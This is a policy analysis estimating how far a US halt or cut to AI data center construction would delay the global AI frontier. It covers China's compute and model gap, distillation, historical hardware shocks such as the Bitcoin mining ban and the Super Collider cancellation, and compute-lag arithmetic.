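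### How much less compute China has

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 23 million. That is under 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6% within the estimate's range. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Chinese chips also have weaker software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

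High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips it will make in 2026, half will use a slower kind of memory, and about a third will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% as much compute as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. It uses 170 megawatts, about 14% of Colossus 2's power, so it gets roughly half as much compute per watt. The site cost $6.4 billion, about the same per gigawatt as Epoch AI's estimate for a typical AI data center, so Huawei paid roughly twice as much per unit of compute.

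Smuggling adds a lot to China's chip supply. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, based on evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and of chips on sale in China. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

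The compute gap between individual companies is wider than the gap between the countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI), combined. Export controls explain only part of this. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than those two even without the controls. China's experience is therefore better evidence about the effects of having little compute than about the effects of the controls.

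### How far behind Chinese models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3, 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models roughly indicates how far China is behind the US. This measure leaves out the closed models that some Chinese companies sell.

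Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several benchmarks into one index. The index probably makes Chinese models look stronger than they are. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model was about a month and a half behind on this index but about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for each test's difficulty. K3 also scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems.

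Cybersecurity tests show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on these tests in October 2026, six to seven months behind. In July the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). These tests cover only one skill, but general benchmarks can make a model look better than it is, since developers can train for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

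The gap has stayed roughly the same. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. In October 2025 open-weight models were still about three months behind on average, and in early 2026 about four. RAND also argued that the larger US stock of chips would still matter if the models were equally good, because benchmark scores don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run.

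All of these comparisons leave out American models that the public can't use, which are part of the frontier. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public in June. Measured from that release, the gap would be three and a half months shorter than if measured from the day Anthropic's staff got access. Chinese companies also use their own models before releasing them, so the comparisons probably understate the gap by less than that.

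Most estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. For a US slowdown, it is more useful to estimate how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 estimated in July that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's estimated score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The recent trends of Moonshot and Z.AI alone implied just under nine months. Raschka's December figure implies that Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, which would make the gap less than eight months by that measure, which is more favorable to Chinese models. A range of six to 12 months seems reasonable, with eight as a middle value.

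### Why the gap is smaller than the compute gap suggests

Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the leader's compute, and each developer's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's has. The Chinese developer then reaches any given amount of compute 20 months after the leader. If it had to find its own methods, its capabilities would also lag by 20 months under the proportional model.

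A developer that can use American methods as soon as they appear is short only of compute, so its gap is smaller:

**months behind = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly improvement in methods)**

China can narrow the gap further by distillation, which now usually means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. The table uses a threefold reduction, which shrinks a tenfold compute gap to about 3.3-fold.

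| What the Chinese developer uses | Gap if methods improve 3-fold a year | Gap if methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own methods | 20 months | 20 months |
| American methods, with no delay | 11 months | 7 months |
| American methods and distillation | 6 months | 4 months |

The last row is close to the measured gap. The true figures should be somewhat higher than those in the last two rows, because copying takes time and a new training run alone can take three months. Still, a country could stay this close to the leader even if compute is important.

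Some evidence suggests that compute matters less than the proportional model implies. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was surprised that the best closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, though the o1 figure is a guess. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), match models three or four times as large. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts credit such efficiency for part of China's progress.

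But efficiency gains narrow the gap only if they help Chinese developers more than American ones. American companies can read Chinese papers and examine Chinese open models, and if both sides adopt the same method, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. American developers also run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Epoch AI concludes that Chinese developers are unlikely to find new methods faster than American developers, who have more compute.

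The evidence for borrowing is stronger. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Distillation takes little data. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that researchers who tested models for signs of distillation ranked several Chinese ones at or near the top. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, using data taken from American developers, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

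But distillation can't be the whole explanation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it mostly supplies starting data, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which a developer has to do itself. Distilled models also get worse as they get smaller. R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a US math competition set, while a distilled model almost as large solved 73% and one a fifth of R1's size solved 56%. In April 2026 a White House memorandum argued that distilled models perform comparably to the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills.

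### What happened when the US clamped down

In late 2026 Chinese developers began to lose some of this access, which is an early test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but didn't. One unnamed source said better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

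If each Moonshot release still brought the same improvement, releasing half as often would halve the company's pace. Such a large drop would be hard to explain if compute mattered little. But longer intervals might bring larger improvements, in which case the pace would fall by less than half. Moonshot's estimate is also a forecast from unnamed people, and it assumes the company loses all foreign chips. Z.AI's delay has already happened, but models often come out late for ordinary reasons, and the company released GLM-5.4 in the meantime.

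Anthropic also says that Chinese developers are short of compute and stay close through distillation and loopholes in the export rules. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its view deserves less weight than what they do. They have bought smuggled chips at a markup and rented chips abroad, which would make little sense if better methods could easily replace compute.

On balance, borrowing from the leaders explains China's small gap better than the idea that compute is unimportant. Chinese efficiency gains are real, but they don't justify a much lower estimate of how a compute shortage would affect the leaders, who have no one ahead of them to copy.

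### How China limits the global delay

If a US slowdown had no effect on China, the global delay could never exceed China's gap:

**global lag = the smaller of the US lag and China's gap**

The American delay and China's lag are both measured against the path American developers would have followed without a cut. If American developers ran 20 months late and China was eight months behind that path, Chinese systems would take the lead, and the global frontier would be eight months late.

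This limit matters only for very deep cuts. A 50% cut with no leakage would delay world compute by about six months, so American developers would probably stay ahead. A full cut would delay it by about 17 months, enough for China to take the lead if its own progress continued as planned.

China's progress probably wouldn't continue as planned if the United States slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters is the one after a US slowdown. They distinguish the progress China makes with its own compute, talent and data from the progress it owes to the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help Chinese researchers get from American models.

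Suppose each month of US delay also delays China by some fraction of a month. If China starts eight months behind, it takes the lead only when the US delay exceeds eight months divided by one minus that fraction.

| Delay to China per month of US lag | US lag at which China takes the lead | Global lag if the US lag is 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8 months |
| A quarter of a month | 11 months | 13 months |
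| Half a month | 16 months | 18 months |
| Three-quarters of a month | 32 months | 20 months |
| One month | never | 20 months |

Nobody has measured this fraction, but it is probably well above zero. Copying and distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. As Chinese models caught up with slowed American ones, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and their pace would depend more on China's own compute. The gap between Chinese models and the planned American path would then gradually move from its present size toward the 20 months in the first row of the earlier table.

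Even the 20-month estimate assumes that Chinese compute keeps growing fourfold a year, which domestic chips couldn't support. If Nvidia's output grows 2.3-fold a year, 1% of its 2028 output would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, only about 40% more than Huawei will make in 2026. China could still add smuggled and rented chips, but the November rule makes renting harder.

A US construction slowdown could also help China get chips. If American companies had nowhere to install the chips they had ordered, Nvidia would have more reason to ask Washington for licenses to sell H200s to China, and smugglers would find chips easier to buy. How many reached China would depend on the export rules. If the Moratorium Act's export ban fully cut off sales, China would have little beyond its own chips and smuggled ones. In that case, China's present gap with the US would do little to limit the global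 delay.

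## What happened when bans and shortages hit hardware before?

Export controls have kept China short of chips for four years. In four older episodes, a ban, a budget vote or a flood took away hardware, or the places to run it, much more abruptly. The losses lasted from about six months to more than 16 years, and the reasons they varied so much help show how long the harm from an AI data center slowdown would last.

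### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that race to solve puzzles by guessing, and the winners earn new bitcoins. Analysts measure the world's mining power by how many guesses these computers make per second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance splits the total by country, using location data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their winnings.

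China's share of Bitcoin mining power had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the Chinese government announced a ban, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. Rauchs (2021) reports in *Geographic shift* that world mining power fell 38% in June 2021, which suggests that Chinese miners all switched off at about the same time. That drop was almost as large as the first-year shock from a full halt to US data center construction, which would leave the world's AI compute about 43% below plan if there were no leakage.

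Bitcoin mining power recovered quickly after reaching its lowest point on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it was almost back to its level before the ban. In February 2022 it reached a record, 28% above the December figure, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Share of world mining power | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
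| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |

*The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks carrying bitcoin mining machines from China into Kazakhstan, and other machines crossing the Pacific, mainly to the United States. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains why miners moved them. The number of new bitcoins doesn't depend on how many computers are mining, so when some miners stop, the rest earn more. A 38% fall in mining power raises the remaining miners' earnings by about 60%, and using the idle machines in China was the quickest way to get those higher earnings.

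Part of the recovery happened inside China. Its reported share of world mining rose from zero to 22% in September 2021, far too fast for anyone to have built that many new sites. Cambridge Judge Business School thinks many miners had never stopped and had hidden their locations behind foreign internet addresses. By its figures, China accounted for about 40 of the 67 exahashes per second (billion billion guesses per second) of mining power the world gained between August and January. Mining power outside China stood at about 148 exahashes per second in January 2022, roughly the world total a year earlier, so relocation alone had not made up the loss after seven months. China still had 14% of world mining in October 2025, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025).

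Kazakhstan's mining boom also ended badly. Its mining power peaked in October 2021, then repeated power outages and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on mining and cracked down on unregistered miners. A small country that took in tens of gigawatts of AI data centers could face similar problems.

### Singapore's pause and the rise of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much electricity and water, and it lifted the pause in 2022. The country had been adding roughly 150 megawatts a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. That is less than 1% of the 16.5 gigawatts a year that Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) forecasts will be added worldwide in 2026 and 2027.

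Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021, according to a minister's count in the Leader of the Opposition's *Steps to Reduce Carbon Footprint of Data Centres in Singapore* (2022). By mid-2026 it had 1,118 megawatts, according to BusinessToday's *Johor Propels Malaysia In Asia Pacific As The Region’s Largest Data Centre* (2026). Had it added 150 megawatts a year, it would have had around 1,750, about 600 more than it did.

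Much of the missing capacity opened across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which had cheaper power and plenty of land. Johor had only 10 megawatts at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. EdgeProp's *New data centre demand has not stopped benefit Johor* reports that the data center company GDS broke ground on its campus there in April 2022, and that the Malaysian boom sped up at the end of that year. Builders had waited about three years, perhaps because they expected Singapore to relent. Humphreys (2026) reports that Johor's capacity then rose from 400 to 897 megawatts in one year, apparently 2025. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 megawatts in operation, according to *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026).

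Johor therefore made up Singapore's shortfall some time in 2025, about six years after the pause began. At the start of that year Singapore was about 500 megawatts short, and Johor's 400 megawatts would have covered 80% of the gap. That share is larger than the highest leakage estimate for a US cut, which is 40% after three years and 65% after five.

Johor's growth probably overstates leakage, though. AI demand was rising across the region, and Chinese companies wanted to rent chips in Malaysia, so Johor would have built a lot even if Singapore had never stopped. Singapore's pause was also far smaller than a 50% US cut, which would displace 31 gigawatts a year, about 200 times what Singapore had been adding. No neighbor could absorb that as Johor absorbed Singapore's overflow. Even Johor has almost no spare room now, with only 0.7% of its rentable capacity vacant, according to BusinessToday.

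Singapore's data center growth didn't recover when the government lifted its pause. EdgeProp reports that the government limits new applications to 60 megawatts a year, 40% of the earlier pace. If Texas or Georgia ended a pause with a similar fixed quota, the cut in new capacity would outlast the pause and get larger each year, because planned US additions are growing.

### The floods that shut Thailand's hard drive factories

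In October 2011, floods covered much of Thailand's industrial belt. The country made about 40% of the world's hard drives, and the floods disrupted at least a quarter of world production, according to estimates by the research firm IDC in PresseBox.

Western Digital restarted production after 46 days, according to the case study *Crisis management*. CDRinfo reported that world shipments were 29% below their pre-flood level in the last quarter of 2011 and 17% below it in the first quarter of 2012. The shortfall over the two quarters was about 80 million drives, or six weeks of normal output. The research firm IHS expected production to recover completely by the third quarter of 2012, less than a year after the floods (Evertiq, *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014*, 2012).

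Prices took much longer to come down. The average drive price rose from $51 to $66 within a quarter, and one popular two-terabyte model rose from $70 to $245 in less than a month. The best record comes from Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk. Its *Farming Hard Drives* reports that the company paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and didn't see that price again until September 2013. Industry watchers had predicted a recovery within three months to a year.

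Backblaze got around part of the shortage by switching manufacturers and, when ordinary drives got too expensive, buying external ones and taking them out of their cases. When drives became hard to find, it asked friends and customers to buy them for it. Over two years it paid about 30% more than it would have if prices had kept falling, but it avoided more than half of the extra cost of buying the same drives as before. AI developers in a chip shortage would have similar options, such as renting older chips or using a mix of chip types.

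It is harder to say whether the floods did permanent damage. The price of storage had fallen by 30 to 40% a year for 30 years. At that rate, a gigabyte in September 2013 would have cost Backblaze at most half of what it paid. According to *Patting Myself On Back* (2017), a post on DSHR's Blog about the economics of long-term storage, drives in 2014 cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. Backblaze's price roughly halved between 2013 and 2017, a decline of about 16% a year. The floods can explain the two-year price spike, but they didn't start the longer slowdown, because prices had already begun to fall more slowly in 2010, a year before the floods.

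The floods may also have had a lasting effect on competition among drive makers. In ERIA's *Vulnerability of Agricultural Production Networks and Global Food Value Chains*, Nakata, Sawada and Sekiguchi point out that shipments recovered quickly but settled at a lower level than before, while prices and profit margins stayed high. Mergers had cut the number of drive makers from seven to three in ten years, and the last two deals closed within months of the floods. The economists suspect the shortage helped the remaining companies behave like a cartel, but say proving it would take more detailed data. Falling demand for desktop and laptop computers probably also held shipments down.

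High-bandwidth memory for AI chips also comes almost entirely from three companies. If a US halt made them delay new factories, they might have little reason to return quickly to their earlier expansion plans once it ended, because scarcity would keep their margins high.

### The collider Texas didn't finish

The Superconducting Super Collider was a single machine, whereas in the other three episodes many machines or factories could do the same job. It would have sent protons around an 87-kilometer underground ring near Dallas and smashed them together at an energy of 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Congress canceled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion, according to Riordan (2016).

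Only one planned machine could take over the Texas collider's work. CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, wanted to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in a 27-kilometer tunnel it already had, but the project was still unapproved in mid-1993. The American cancellation helped, because the Texas project had made some people doubt that Europe needed its own collider. CERN's council approved the LHC in December 1994. Protons first circulated in September 2008, but nine days later an electrical fault damaged the magnets, and repairs took more than a year. High-energy collisions began on March 30, 2010, 16 years after the Texas project was canceled. On July 4, 2012, CERN's physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, which both machines were meant to find (CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*).

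The delay to physics was shorter than 16 years, because the Texas machine wouldn't have been ready in 1993 either. Its completion date had slipped from 1996 to 1999 and then to the end of 2002, while its expected cost had risen from $5.3 billion to over $11 billion, as Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule*, told Congress. The LHC needed 27 months of high-energy running to find the Higgs. If the Texas collider had needed the same, the delay depends on when it would have opened:

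| Opening date of the Texas collider | Higgs found | Delay caused by the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 1999, the plan as of 1991 | early 2002 | about 10 years |
| End of 2002, the plan as of 1993 | spring 2005 | about 7 years |
| End of 2005, after one more slip of three years | spring 2008 | about 4 years |

A physicist quoted in Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom's Breadth of Discovering the God Particle* estimated the loss at 10 to 15 years, but that assumes the early schedule would have held. Seven years is a more reasonable middle estimate. Rezendes also warned that Texas might never finish the collider if annual funding stayed flat, in which case the cancellation caused no delay.

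After the United States canceled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, work moved to the LHC in Europe. The United States later agreed to contribute $531 million to the LHC, about 6% of the $9 billion or more that remained to be spent in Texas. The LHC's designers aimed for 14 TeV, and no collider has come close to the 40 TeV planned for Texas.

The smaller LHC still achieved the main goal, finding the Higgs, while running at about half its design energy. Riordan argues that a 20 TeV American collider, or a cheaper extension of an existing laboratory, would probably have survived the budget fights and found the particle long before the LHC did.

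### Did the losses last?

Under the proportional model, capability stays behind for as long as compute does. The model doesn't predict how long compute will stay behind, so the recoveries of Bitcoin mining and hard drive production aren't evidence against it.

In the model, a temporary cut causes a temporary loss. Suppose the 50% cut lasted one year with no leakage, and builders then immediately returned to their original plans. World compute would be about three months behind plan at the end of that year, a little over one month behind a year later, and about two weeks behind a year after that. The gap would shrink because the missing chips would soon be a small part of a much larger total. Capability would catch up more slowly, because developers would have skipped some experiments and found some methods late.

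"Recovery" also has a weaker meaning in these episodes than for AI. Analysts called Bitcoin mining recovered when it regained its old level. If mining would otherwise have kept growing, it was about seven months behind where it would have been in December 2021. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown, because miners add machines when the price of bitcoin rises. Backblaze was likewise two years behind in September 2013, when it could again buy storage at the 2011 price.

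By that weaker standard, the AI industry might never need to recover. In the first year of a 50% US cut with no leakage, the world would still install about 60% more new compute than the year before. Compute would fall short only of the planned path, and catching up would require extra building on top of already fast planned growth.

### What made some recoveries quick

Bitcoin miners could move their machines and run them almost anywhere with cheap power, and no single site mattered much. The collider had none of these advantages.

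| Case, with time to recover | Could the equipment move? | Spare sites | One large site or many small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, 6 months | Yes, by truck or ship | Many | Many small |
| Thai drive factories, about 1 year for output and 2 for prices | Not quickly, so owners repaired them | Some, at less damaged rivals | Several large |
| Singapore data centers, about 6 years | Servers could, buildings couldn't | Almost none nearby | Many medium-sized |
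| Super Collider, 16 years | No | One smaller tunnel | One |
| AI data centers | Chips can if export rules allow, buildings can't | Few | Many, but with a few giant campuses |

A US construction halt would mostly strand chips that haven't been installed yet, which are easier to send abroad than cryptocurrency mining machines already in use. The law is the bigger obstacle. Miners could take their machines out of China, but an American company may need an export license for its chips and may have to pay the tax that Trump has threatened. The Moratorium Act would make AI chips about as immovable as the collider.

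**Spare sites.** Ibañez and colleagues note that Bitcoin mining needs few workers and can run without a grid connection. An AI campus needs hundreds of megawatts of reliable power, and few sites with that much power were unused in late 2026. In this respect, AI data centers are much more like Singapore's data centers than like Bitcoin mines. Johor started with almost no data center capacity and took years to build a significant amount.

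Owners of expensive equipment have a strong reason to move it somewhere they can use it. A gigawatt's worth of AI servers and networking costs about $26 billion and loses roughly a quarter of its useful life at the frontier for each year it sits in a warehouse. But this applies only to chips that companies have already bought. China's miners owned their machines when the ban came, so moving them was better than scrapping them. A company facing a US halt in 2028 could cancel or postpone much of its order, and factories might then never make the chips.

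Before the AI boom, a data center typically needed 10 to 25 megawatts, according to a Gartner analyst quoted in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Some new ones need 2 gigawatts, and one in Louisiana will need 5. Small sites are easier to replace, and in China they were easier to hide. Nobody could run a gigawatt campus in secret, so operators could not evade a US ban at home as miners evaded China's mining ban.

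Experiments and customer requests could still spread out as mining did, but the largest training runs are harder to disperse, like the collider. Even so, no single campus is as hard to replace as the Texas machine. The five leading developers have separate sites, and a company that lost its biggest one could put new chips into an older building, much as CERN reused its tunnel, and do a smaller training run than planned. That may be enough to reach the next milestone, just as a collider smaller than the Texas one was enough to find the Higgs. But if the best new methods work only in the largest models, the milestone would have to wait for the larger site.

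## How many months would the global frontier slip?

Published estimates of the delay from a compute slowdown range from a few months to nine years, mainly because they assume very different slowdowns. Applying the same arithmetic to the three reference cuts gives an estimated delay after three years of less than a month under the mild cut, about three to six months under the half cut, and about 8.5 to 15 months under the full cut.

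### Published estimates

When Senator Sanders announced his moratorium bill in March 2026, some people who share his fears about advanced AI argued that even a full year without new construction might delay frontier AI by only a few months. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would put their money into better research or into power plants for later sites. Developers could also keep improving the software around a model, such as the tools an agent uses, which takes little compute.

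A one-year halt would probably delay the global frontier by several months. Suppose world compute is on course to triple in a year, with 72% of the additions going to the United States. If the US adds nothing and no blocked compute moves abroad, the world ends the year with 1.56 times its starting compute instead of three times. On the original path, it would have reached that level in just under five months, so it is about seven months behind.

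Seven months is still a real delay. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) criticizes a habit of treating any temporary delay as no delay at all.

The longest estimates come from the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. In one informal run, a developer's compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, which delays the model's "Automated Coder" milestone from 2030 to 2039. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, the milestone arrives only about a year late, because by then the developer already has most of the compute it needs.

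A total freeze is much harsher than the full US cut. If other countries built as planned, world compute would still grow about eightfold in three years with no US construction. The Automated Coder milestone may also be closer than assumed in the runs. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which built the model, reported that one of its forecasters had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In that case, a US slowdown that starts to limit compute in 2028 would come too late to delay the milestone much, though it could still slow what follows. In the run with a 2029 freeze, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence grows from 16 months to four years.

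METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that its forecast date is most sensitive to how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly better AI turns into automated research. Researchers have measured neither well, and both also affect how much a developer loses when it has fewer chips. Any estimate of the delay therefore has a wide margin of error, even if the size of the cut in chips is known exactly.

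### Two meanings of a sustained cut

A cut that lasts for years can reduce compute in two ways, and the difference matters a lot by the third year.

In a steady cut, each year's additions of compute fall a fixed share below the original plan. In a compounding cut, the same share is cut from additions scaled to the compute the world has actually reached, so each year's shortfall also reduces the next year's additions.

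The half cut with no leakage removes 36% of world additions. Without the cut, a stock of compute that starts at 1 and triples every year would reach 3, then 9, then 27, with yearly additions of 2, 6 and 18.

- In a steady cut, the world adds 64% of each planned amount, or 1.28, 3.84 and 11.52. It ends the third year with 17.64.
- In a compounding cut, the world adds 64% of twice its current stock each year, because tripling means adding twice what is already there. Its compute grows 2.28-fold a year and reaches 11.85.

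The lag is the time since the planned path passed the same level:

**lag in months = 12 × ln(planned compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ ln(3)**

| End of year | Planned compute | Steady cut | Lag | Compounding cut | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.28 | 3.0 months | 2.28 | 3.0 months |
| 2 | 9 | 6.12 | 4.2 months | 5.20 | 6.0 months |
| 3 | 27 | 17.64 | 4.6 months | 11.85 | 9.0 months |
| 5 | 243 | 155.9 | 4.8 months | 61.6 | 15.0 months |

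The lag from a steady cut levels off at just under five months, but a compounding cut adds three months of lag every year because compute keeps growing more slowly than planned.

The reference cuts are steady, meaning they keep US additions a fixed percentage below plan. A compounding cut requires more than blocked sites. By the third year of the example, a compounding cut puts US additions 71% below plan instead of 50%, and additions in other countries 42% below plan, even though no American law applies to them.

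The investment loop could make the cut compound, and chip factories might expand more slowly, which would hurt buyers everywhere. But both effects would have to be severe for the cut to compound fully, so the compounding figures are best read as the high end of the range.

### The lag after three years

The table gives the lag in world compute three years after a cut begins, which is the end of 2030 for cuts that start with the 2028 additions. The first number in each range is for a steady cut and the second is for a compounding cut.

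| US cut | Compute triples yearly, no leakage | Compute triples yearly, 50% leakage | Compute grows 2.5-fold, no leakage | Compute grows 2.5-fold, 50% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (6%) | 0.5–1 months | 0.2–0.5 | 0.5–1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Half (50%) | 4.6–9 | 2.1–4.2 | 5.4–9.6 | 2.4–4.5 |
| Full (100%) | 13–21 | 4.6–9 | 15–22 | 5.4–9.6 |

The full cut with no leakage removes 72% of world additions. In a steady cut, the world adds 28% of the planned 26 units, or 7.28, and is at 8.28 after 36 months. The planned path passed that level after 23 months, so the world is 13 months behind. In a compounding cut, compute grows only 1.56-fold a year and reaches 3.80. The planned path passed that level after about 15 months, so the world is 21 months behind.

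A full cut with 50% leakage gives the same lag as a half cut with no leakage, because both remove 36% of world additions. Slower planned growth makes every lag a little longer.

The lag at a given date can be much shorter than the delay to a particular milestone. After three years of a compounding half cut, the world is nine months behind, but it reaches the amount of compute planned for that date 12 months late because it has to add the remaining compute at the slower pace. For a compounding full cut, the lag is 21 months and the delay is almost four and a half years. Under a steady cut, the two measures are nearly equal, at 4.6 and 4.7 months for the half cut.

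This helps explain why Whitfill and colleagues found delays of several years. They forecast that OpenAI's compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, which resembles a compounding cut, and they measure the delay to distant milestones. Their website lets anyone enter a different path for compute and see the time horizons it implies.

### From compute to capability

In the proportional model, capability lags by as many months as compute does. The first adjustment is for leakage, the share of blocked compute that moves abroad. Other countries could probably host about 20% of the blocked compute within three years of a half cut and 12% within three years of a full cut, much less than the 50% in the table. Leakage from the mild cut is close to zero because companies would mostly wait or move to another state.

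The second adjustment accounts for human researchers. If companies keep hiring as planned, their researchers keep finding better methods, and the delay in capability is about 83% as long as the delay in compute when compute triples yearly.

| After three years, compute tripling yearly | Mild cut | Half cut | Full cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute lag, no leakage | 0.5–1 months | 4.6–9 | 13–21 |
| Compute lag, middle leakage estimates | 0.5–1 | 3.5–7 | 10–18 |
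| Capability lag, hiring continues as planned | 0.4–0.8 | 2.9–5.8 | 8.5–15 |

Spare sites and chip replacement might offset most of the mild cut.

If companies also hired less, the figure in the last row would be closer to the compute lag. That is more likely in a compounding cut, where a lack of money would limit both chips and staff.

### Who absorbs the shortage

By the time a 2028 cut took hold, leading developers could already have taken over most of the chips they could get from other companies. Their total compute would then fall short by about the same percentage as the world's.

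Developers would still choose how to divide the shortage between research and customers. In a steady half cut with 20% leakage, a developer's compute is 28% below plan after three years. If it had planned to split its compute evenly and takes two-thirds of the shortage from the customers' half, research compute falls 18% below plan, and the capability lag shrinks from 2.9 months to 1.8. Compute for customers falls 37% below plan but is still about 17 times its level three years earlier.

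MacCarthy and Klaus expect developers to protect customers instead. They point out that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has plateaued at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools, and that businesses are moving to cheaper open-weight models. If research took two-thirds of the shortage, its compute would be 37% below plan, and the capability lag would be 4.2 months.

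Developers still seem more likely to protect research. The 11% figure shows that most buyers don't need the largest model today, but developers also use their best models to train cheaper ones and speed up their own research.

A full cut leaves developers much less room to protect research. In a steady full cut, taking two-thirds of the shortage from customers would leave them with 81% less compute than planned, and capability would lag by a little under five months instead of 8.5. In a compounding full cut, developers couldn't do this, because two-thirds of the shortage would be more than all the compute planned for customers. Lost revenue would also make a steady cut more like a compounding one, so part of the gain from protecting research would disappear in later years.

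### Adding AI researchers

Ten months of compute lag causes five to ten months of capability lag, depending on how easily AI labor replaces experiments. A steady 50% cut would therefore cause 1.8 to 3.5 months of capability lag.

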